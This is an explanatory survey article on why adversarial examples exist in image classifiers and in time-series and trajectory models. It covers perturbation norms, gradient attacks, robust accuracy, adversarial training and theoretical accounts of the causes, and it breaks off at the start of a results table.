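# Why adversarial examples exist, and how robust time-series and trajectory models can be made

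## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model's output becomes wrong, even though the right answer has stayed the same. The usual illustration, which also opens *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. A neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, fitted to labelled data) classifies the photograph correctly. After someone adds a faint, carefully chosen pattern to the pixels, the network classifies it as another animal, although a person still sees the same panda.

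Researchers have known about adversarial examples in image classifiers since 2013 and still disagree about why they exist. They also matter for models of time-ordered data, such as a heart trace or a pedestrian's recent positions.

The definition has two parts: the output changes, and the right answer does not. Write $p(c'\mid x)$ for the probability that a classifier assigns to class $c'$ given input $x$, and $c^*$ for the correct class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put two conditions on the change $\delta$:

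$$\arg\max_{c'}\, p(c'\mid x+\delta)\neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

On the left, the most probable class is no longer the correct one. On the right, the size of the change, measured by a norm, stays within a limit $\epsilon$. The formula assumes that $c^*$ is still the right answer for the changed input, so whoever sets $\epsilon$ has to choose a value so small that nobody would relabel the input.

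The perturbation set contains the changes an attacker may make. For a pedestrian's path, it might contain every shift of at most 0.25 m per recorded position. For images, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a principled limit of 1/255 of the brightness range in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image discards finer detail, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. In practice, researchers allow much larger changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because its pixels are essentially either "ink" or "no ink".

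### Two ways to measure a change

An attacker might add either (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.2, 0, 0, 0) to an input of four numbers. The L2 norm, or straight-line length, is the square root of the summed squares, which is 0.2 for both changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, which is 0.1 for the spread-out change and 0.2 for the concentrated one. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the spread-out change, while an L2 limit of 0.2 allows either.

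The difference grows with the number of coordinates. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A change that uses the full limit at every coordinate has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that researchers also use on CIFAR-10. So a robustness figure means little without the norm and limit used to measure it.

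### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 length, that makes a network output a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard optimiser to approximate the solution. The optimiser found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

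Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

Changes computed against one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images, computed adversarial examples against one of them and enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore fool a model without seeing its weights, by computing adversarial examples against a substitute. This is a black-box attack, whereas in a white-box attack the attacker knows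 the weights.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny effects add up. They used the same reasoning to design an attack that needs only one extra computation per input.

### Searching with gradients

Training relies on a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. To train, one computes how the loss varies with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss varies with each input number, which is the gradient $\nabla_x L$. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, then moves every coordinate by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

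$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

If the gradient at a four-number input is (0.3, −2, 0.01, 1) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The third coordinate hardly affects the loss but moves as far as the others, because an L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately. On MNIST, with $\epsilon=0.25$, this one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

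A single step is only as good as the assumption that the loss rises in a straight line over the whole distance. The iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ returns the nearest allowed input. For an L-infinity limit, it clips each coordinate that exceeds the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters. They launched the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other method restricted to gradients would do significantly better, but they conceded that isolated inputs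 with much higher losses might still exist without such methods finding them.

### Robust accuracy and hidden gradients

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. It can be much lower than ordinary (clean) accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

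Evaluators cannot try every allowed change to an input of 3,072 numbers, so they run strong attacks and count the input as robust if all of them fail. Because these attacks can miss a harmful change, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

It became clear in 2018 how misleading the bound can be. Gradient-based attacks need a usable gradient, and a defence can make the gradient unusable without removing any adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how this can happen. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw class scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the winning probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10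 defence, nearly every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate, and lower, estimate of robust accuracy.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on hidden gradients, caused by operations without a derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. The two defences without hidden gradients both used a form of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

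The same work lists five warning signs of hidden gradients, including a one-step attack that beats an iterated one and an attack with no size limit that still fails on some inputs. Later authors began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of a sound evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject this view in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the signs do not cover all cases. Defences that inject random noise are a particular concern.

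Standardised attacks have helped more than checklists. Croce and Hein combined four attacks that need no tuning, one of which works without gradients, into AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically built new combinations of attacks, tested them on 45 leading defences and improved on the best known evaluation in 29 cases. Reported robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used as well as on the model.

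### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, with $S$ as the perturbation set and $\mathcal{D}$ as the source of the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

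The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. In practice, each round takes a batch of training examples, runs PGD on each one, and updates the weights using the attacked versions in place of the originals, with the labels unchanged. The attacks must be recomputed each round because the network has changed.

Training on changes chosen to cause errors protects a model much better than training on random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean digits and digits altered by a one-step attack, and error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise within the same limit instead, that error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

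A tiny worst-case loss for every input would guarantee that no allowed change could cause an error, but PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low training loss does not rule out errors from changes that PGD did not find. The procedure also needs larger networks than ordinary training does, and it has not closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 defended models at the same 8/255 limit. The most robust model has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, and the averages across all 98 are 53.44% robust and 87.49% clean.

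Robustness can also be guaranteed without running an attack, by bounding the classifier's Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, or the smallest $K$ such that $\|f(x+r)-f(x)\|\le K\|r\|$ for every $x$ and $r$. If both norms are L2 and a classifier's top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,K)$ can reverse their order. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of each layer of a well-known image network and noted that the product of these bounds is a bound for the whole network. The bounds for the eight main layers alone multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. A small bound would guarantee some robustness, but a large one does not show that adversarial examples exist.

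### Sequence tasks

A sequence model does one of two jobs with a time-ordered record. The first is to classify it. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) defines this task using the example of detecting heart disease from a patient's electrocardiogram. Everything said so far about image classifiers also applies to this task, with readings in place of pixels.

Or the model may forecast how the record continues. A pedestrian predictor typically receives 8 past positions in the plane, which is only 16 numbers, and outputs a path. A forecaster of electricity demand or traffic may receive hundreds of readings. The usual score for a path is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted positions $\hat y_t$ and the true positions $y_t$ over the $T$ steps of the forecast:

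$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y_t-y_t\|_2 .$$

If a model misses three future positions by 0.1 m, 0.4 m and 1.0 m, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 m. A forecast that runs parallel to the true path and misses every position by 0.5 m has the same ADE, so the ADE alone is not enough to tell whether an attack shifted the forecast or bent it.

The gradient search used against classifiers applies directly to trajectory forecasting, with the average displacement error (ADE) in place of the classification loss. Adversarial examples are harder to define for forecasts because there is no class to flip, so researchers must decide how much extra error counts as a failure. A changed forecast is also not necessarily wrong, since a different past can lead to a different future.

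### What the candidate explanations predict

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) collects half a dozen explanations, and more have appeared since. Four families of explanation matter most for defences.

According to the brittle-features account, networks rely on patterns that predict the label well, but a small change to the input can make these patterns point to the wrong label. If this is why adversarial examples exist, a defence should work when it keeps such patterns out of the training data or makes them useless to the network. It should also reduce clean accuracy somewhat, because the network loses patterns that help it predict the label.

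The geometric account attributes adversarial examples to high-dimensional space itself, where nearly every input may lie close to one that the network misclassifies. In its strict form, it implies that the data and the perturbation limit set a maximum robust accuracy that no defence can exceed. Salvatore and colleagues hold a less pessimistic version, in which adversarial examples arise because the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class has a very high dimension. A defence should then succeed to the extent that it lowers that dimension. A gap between clean and robust accuracy is consistent with both the geometric account and the brittle-features account. Cleaning the training data could distinguish them, because only the brittle-features account gives a reason to expect a large gain from it.

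Others attribute adversarial examples to the training method. They argue that robust weights exist, but ordinary training either settles on different weights or takes far too long to reach the robust ones. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove the second case, slow convergence, for a network of two neurons. If this explanation is right, a different objective or optimiser can produce a robust network from the same data and architecture.

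*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that adversarial examples exist because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions therefore overlap (superposition), and small changes to many features at once add up to a large error. If this is right, networks with more dimensions or fewer features to represent should be harder to attack even after ordinary training, and effective defences should measurably reduce the overlap.

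## Proofs that geometry or training makes networks vulnerable

A neural network consists largely of weighted sums, and Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the way small changes to many inputs add up in such a sum. A score then has the form $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to each coordinate with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from each coordinate with a negative weight raises the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the average absolute weight stays the same, this increase grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon$.

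### The linear argument in numbers

Suppose two classes have inputs with $d$ coordinates. Each coordinate equals $+2/\sqrt d$ in one class and $-2/\sqrt d$ in the other, plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For $d=3072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the means are only $\pm 0.036$, so guessing the class from the sign of one coordinate is right 51.4% of the time.

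Adding up all the coordinates works much better. The sum has mean $\pm2\sqrt d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt d$, so its mean is two standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every coordinate by $4/\sqrt d$ towards the other class, the mean of the sum moves from $\pm2\sqrt d$ to $\mp2\sqrt d$ and accuracy drops to 2.3%. The shift per coordinate is 0.07 standard deviations of the noise for $d=3072$ and 1.0 for $d=16$, the number of coordinates in a pedestrian's 8 past positions.

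The attack in this example requires both weak features and high dimension. If the inputs also had one strong coordinate with mean $\pm2$, a classifier that read only this coordinate would be right 97.7% of the time, and a shift of 0.07 would lower that to 97.3%. If only 16 of the 3,072 weak coordinates were available, a classifier that used their sum would be right about 56% of the time, so there would be no accurate classifier to attack. We therefore can't use the example to choose between the brittle-features account and the geometric one.

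Linearity alone does not explain the weakness either. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) cites work that trained linear classifiers to resist attacks, and the classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is also linear.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Later theorems cover classifiers of any shape. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates theorems that start from the errors a classifier makes on ordinary test data from those that hold even if it makes none.

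The best-known theorem about ordinary errors comes from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by gradient, staying on the starting point's sphere so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, they found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

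Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and $d(E)$ the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, and up to a constant factor,

$$d(E)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. With a factor of 1, which fits the simulations of Gilmer and colleagues, an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions puts the nearest error at most about 0.10 away on average. An error rate of one in a million allows only about 0.21. Making 10,000 times fewer errors therefore just doubles the distance.

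In the proof, the errors lie as far as possible from the rest of the sphere when they form a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. But each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt n$, so nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the area must extend down to about $2.33/\sqrt n$ above the equator, which is close to most points.

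The theorem explains why errors lie close to most inputs, but not why the network makes errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited fresh data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, yet the boundary was wrong along more than half of its 500 axes. When the researchers started the network from perfect weights, further training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. So even in the standard example for the geometric account, the errors come from training and limited data, and they lie close to almost every input because of the geometry.

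### Concentration of measure

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not assume any ordinary errors. Suppose that inputs lie on a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions and that a classifier assigns class $c$ to at most half of it. Draw a random input from class $c$. With probability at least

$$1-V_c\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

the classifier either misclassifies this input or gives a different output somewhere within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The number $V_c$ is the peak density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. It is large when the class crowds into a small region.

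The proof considers the region that the classifier does not assign to $c$, which covers at least half of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality gives the least that a set of a given size can grow when all points within a given distance are added to it. Here it shows that the region grows at least as much as a half-sphere would. In high dimensions, adding a thin strip to a half-sphere is enough to cover nearly the whole sphere. Suppose two classes each fill half of the sphere evenly, so that $V_c=2$. For $n=3072$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, all but about one point in 3.7 million can then be moved into the other class. For $n=16$, the expression is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

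Images fit better into a cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and there the guarantee depends heavily on the norm. In one example, ten classes fill the cube, each spread evenly over a tenth of it, and the classifier makes no mistakes. The inequality that Shafahi and colleagues prove for the cube then implies that at least 94% of inputs lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 of another class. For the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, the guaranteed share is only 13%.

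Shafahi and colleagues also count any nearby change in the classifier's output as an adversarial example, without checking that the true class stays the same. If the true classes are two half-spheres, nearly every point lies close to the equator, and a classifier that changes its output at the equator is correct. The theorem therefore covers adversarial examples in the usual sense only when the true class is constant within distance $\epsilon$ of the original point.

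Other proofs use the same idea in different spaces. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator turns random Gaussian vectors into images. If the generator is smooth, nearby vectors produce nearby images, so concentration among the vectors carries over to the images. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to a broad class of concentrated spaces. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports that, for inputs made of $n$ random bits, an attacker who may change a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt n$ can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%, counting only real mistakes.

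### Directions that lead away from the data

Real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The difference in dimension is called the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of points within $\epsilon$ of this surface. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, so a classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still be wrong in most of the tube.

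They use this to question adversarial training, which corrects a network only in balls around the training points. Take a flat two-dimensional sheet in $d$-dimensional space, with training points on a square grid and balls just wide enough to cover the sheet. By their formula, the balls fill at most a fraction $\pi/d$ of the tube, the set of all points within one ball radius of the sheet. This bound is about 20% for $d=16$ and 0.1% for $d=3072$.

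A method that is reliable only inside the balls therefore leaves almost the whole tube unprotected. But a trained network may well classify points outside the balls correctly too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, even in high codimension, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, can be right throughout the tube. In their example with $k$-dimensional sheets, the ball-based method needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier.

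They also show that a classifier cannot always be as robust as possible in two norms at once. On concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, the best boundary for L2 changes lies midway, 0.15 from each sphere. In 500 dimensions, the best boundary for L-infinity changes comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere at some points. This could explain why an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks kept only 35% accuracy under L2 attacks, a result others had attributed to overfitting.

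Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised the codimension by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. Resetting the inserted pixels to their original values after the attack restored accuracy to 86.25%, so the attack had worked mainly through directions in which the training data never vary.

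This is good evidence that attacks use such directions when they exist, but weak evidence that the directions cause the vulnerability of ordinary networks, because the network without inserted pixels already had a robust accuracy of 0.01%. The attacker also did not know about the reset. An attacker who did could apply the entire allowed perturbation to the original pixels.

### Smooth functions need many parameters

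Bubeck and Sellke (2021) connect robustness with the size of the network in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They assume $n$ training inputs with $d$ coordinates from a concentrated distribution, labels that contain some random noise, and a network with $p$ weights that fits these labels more closely than the noise level. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

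$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Roughly $n$ weights are enough to fit the labels of $n$ training examples, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes roughly $nd$ weights, where $d$ is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The extra weights are needed because a smooth function hardly varies over concentrated inputs, so any one such function is extremely unlikely to match random label noise, and only a very large family of functions is likely to include one that does.

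The law is consistent with the observation by Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training needs larger networks. But a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that a network has adversarial examples, and the law does not apply to networks that do not fit the label noise.

### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024; ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues prove that a network may withstand input changes only $1/\sqrt d$ times as large as the best possible classifier for the same data can, where $d$ is the input dimension.

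In their most demanding example, each input is $x=Az$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$, and $A$ is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers. The label is the last entry of $z$. Inputs with different labels are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest of the $2^d$ possible inputs stays correct under changes of that order.

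The network in the theorem is linear and outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$. It must therefore cancel the effect of all the other entries of $z$, so it can use only the part of $A$'s last column that is perpendicular to the other $d-1$ columns. The full column has length about $\sqrt d$, but the perpendicular part has length about 1, however large $d$ is. An attacker can flip the output by changing only that part.

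This proof relies heavily on requiring exact outputs, whereas an accurate classifier needs only the right sign. Gao and colleagues obtain the same ratio for nonlinear networks by treating the network's gradients as random vectors, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Gao and colleagues' experiments are small, and the evidence is too weak to justify "root cause" in the paper's title. They report 18 runs on trained linear networks with $d=12$, in which the predicted ratio averaged 0.33 and the measured ratio 0.36. They also tested five MNIST images and four ImageNet photographs. The prediction was close for most of these but off by more than a factor of two for one image in each set. For the photographs, they used half the distance from a picture of a spaniel to the nearest picture of an Afghan hound as a crude stand-in for the best classifier. They list more general data, architectures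 and training methods as future work.

The idea goes back to *Trust but Verify* (2019), which noted that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to 10 outputs. This reduction does not fully explain the vulnerability, because a robust classifier for ten digits also has 10 outputs. The vulnerability depends on which input directions control those outputs. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result for compressible networks, such as those in which few neurons matter. These networks can develop a small number of highly sensitive directions, and the paper finds that this weakness persists under adversarial training.

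Gao and colleagues also draw a conclusion that conflicts with the brittle-features account. In their example, the fragile pattern is part of a robust pattern, so removing it from the training data would discard information that a robust classifier needs.

### Real images and human vision

Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to test how far their theorem applies to real images. An impossibility theorem for MNIST would have to hold for every possible set of errors, so a single set that lies far from most digits limits how strong such a theorem could be. They constructed one by placing a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, with 1% of the digits beyond it. If a classifier got everything beyond the boundary wrong and nothing else, the mean distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59.

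An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had a mean distance of 1.3, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a 1.4% error rate and a mean distance of about 5.0. Attacks may overestimate the second distance, but the adversarially trained network was still much more robust despite making more ordinary errors, which is the opposite of the pattern on the spheres. Geometry therefore allows much more robustness on MNIST than ordinary training achieves.

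To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height doubles both the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier and the L2 length of the image, so the fundamental limit stays the same relative to that length. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. After adversarial training, the change that networks tolerated grew in step with the image, as the proof predicts.

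Shafahi and colleagues then compared networks trained on digit images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Dimension cannot explain this difference. They suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out, which lowers the limit on every classifier's robustness. That is plausible, but they measured particular networks, not the limit itself.

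The dataset itself can also limit robustness. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link every two data points within a chosen distance of each other and study the resulting graph. If the data form two tight, well-separated clusters, the graph splits into two pieces, and the piece a point belongs to is a perfectly robust feature. If links connect points throughout the data, every function that varies across the data may have to change quickly somewhere. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the feature they build from the graph is not robust, no robust feature exists.

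Human vision is the most obvious objection to a strict geometric limit. People look at the same photographs, and Garg and colleagues call the lack of robustness one of the most significant differences between human and computer classification. The right answer for a photograph is by definition the one that people give. If people's answers stay the same under every change of up to 8/255, then a robust way of classifying those photographs exists, and no correct theorem can exclude it. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) responds by citing experiments in which adversarial changes that had seemed imperceptible influenced people's classifications. Influencing some answers is still a much weaker effect than the near-total failure of an undefended network.

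### When training finds the fragile network

Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for networks with one hidden layer, whose units output zero unless their weighted input is positive, and for training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Many networks fit such data, but gradient training favours those that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of their weights, and this preference leads to a fragile network.

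A simplified case with 1,000 perpendicular training inputs in 3,072 dimensions shows why. Each input has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier can fit them all by adding up one small contribution per training input. An attacker can then change all 1,000 contributions at once, and changing an input by a length of $\sqrt{3072/1000}\approx1.75$ is enough to reach the decision boundary. Another network could give each training input its own hidden unit, with a threshold at half the value that input produces. Any change shorter than about 27.7 leaves the other 999 units at zero, so their effects cannot add up, and the classification stays the same. But this network needs much larger weights in total, and training tends to produce small ones.

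*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to clustered data, for which the trained network also classifies new inputs well. Gao and colleagues observe that the proofs still require nearly perpendicular inputs or cluster centres, which limits the original theorem to small training sets.

For data in a low-dimensional subspace, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a related result that also explains why codimension matters. In directions where the training data never vary, the training gradient is zero, so the first-layer weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these weights by perturbing the input in those directions. The analysis also suggests using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights, either of which makes the network more robust in those directions.

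The next proofs are less encouraging because they apply to any training procedure that learns from a limited sample. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two Gaussian classes much like those in the linear example. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's summary, robust learning can need on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, or about 55 times as many for $d=3072$, ignoring constants.

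A small sample gives a poor estimate of each coordinate's mean. On ordinary inputs, the errors largely cancel out across thousands of coordinates, but an attacker can push every coordinate in the direction that the classifier has wrongly learned, so that the errors add up. The ellipsoid network of Gilmer and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since it was accurate after a million training points but still had adversarial examples unless it was trained on unlimited data.

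### From a proof to a dataset

A proof about spheres or Gaussians can refute a general claim by providing a counterexample. On the concentric spheres, every adversarial example lay on the data surface, so adversarial examples do not always lie off that surface. Such a proof sets a limit for a real dataset only if its assumptions hold there, and some assumptions are much easier to check than others. For example, the angles between training inputs are easy to compute, and 50,000 pictures with 3,072 coordinates each cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

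The concentration theorems depend on the peak density of each image class, which nobody knows for photographs. Shafahi and colleagues therefore call their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed. Every dataset has some limit on robustness, but its value depends on the data, the norm and the size of the allowed change, and their theorems do not give that value for CIFAR-10.

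The number of input values can also be a misleading guide to how vulnerable a sequence model must be. A forecasting model may read hundreds of values, but neighbouring readings often rise and fall together. The enlarged MNIST digits are an extreme case, because their extra values are exact copies. They show that such copies don't force a network to be more vulnerable, although ordinary training may still make it easier to attack.

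## Experiments that isolate predictive but brittle features

To find out which patterns a network uses to classify photographs, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, changed the training data and kept ordinary training. Proofs about spheres and Gaussians cannot answer this question. They argue that adversarial examples exist because networks rely on predictive but brittle patterns, and add that people do not notice these patterns.

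### Useful and robustly useful features

For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each input:

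$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the perturbation set. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$.

Suppose $y\cdot f(x)$ averages 0.4. If an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 on any input, the average stays at 0.3 or more and the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 0.6 on every input, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label, as the weak coordinates did in the earlier Gaussian example. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not.

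The case for brittle features rests on the experiments, because the formal definition includes more than Ilyas and colleagues intended. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) combines a robust, useful feature with a useless quantity that is easy to change. The result counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although everything predictive in it is robust. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) objects that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one with the same values on all the data.

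### Filtering the training images

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They trained a network adversarially with an L2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image, say a dog, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output.
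3. They took another training image at random, say a ship, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as the dog.
4. They labelled the adjusted image "dog" and trained a new network on all such images in the ordinary way.

They chose the starting image without regard to the label, so only the features that the adversarially trained network uses, and not whatever remains of the ship, should help to predict "dog". As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

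| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
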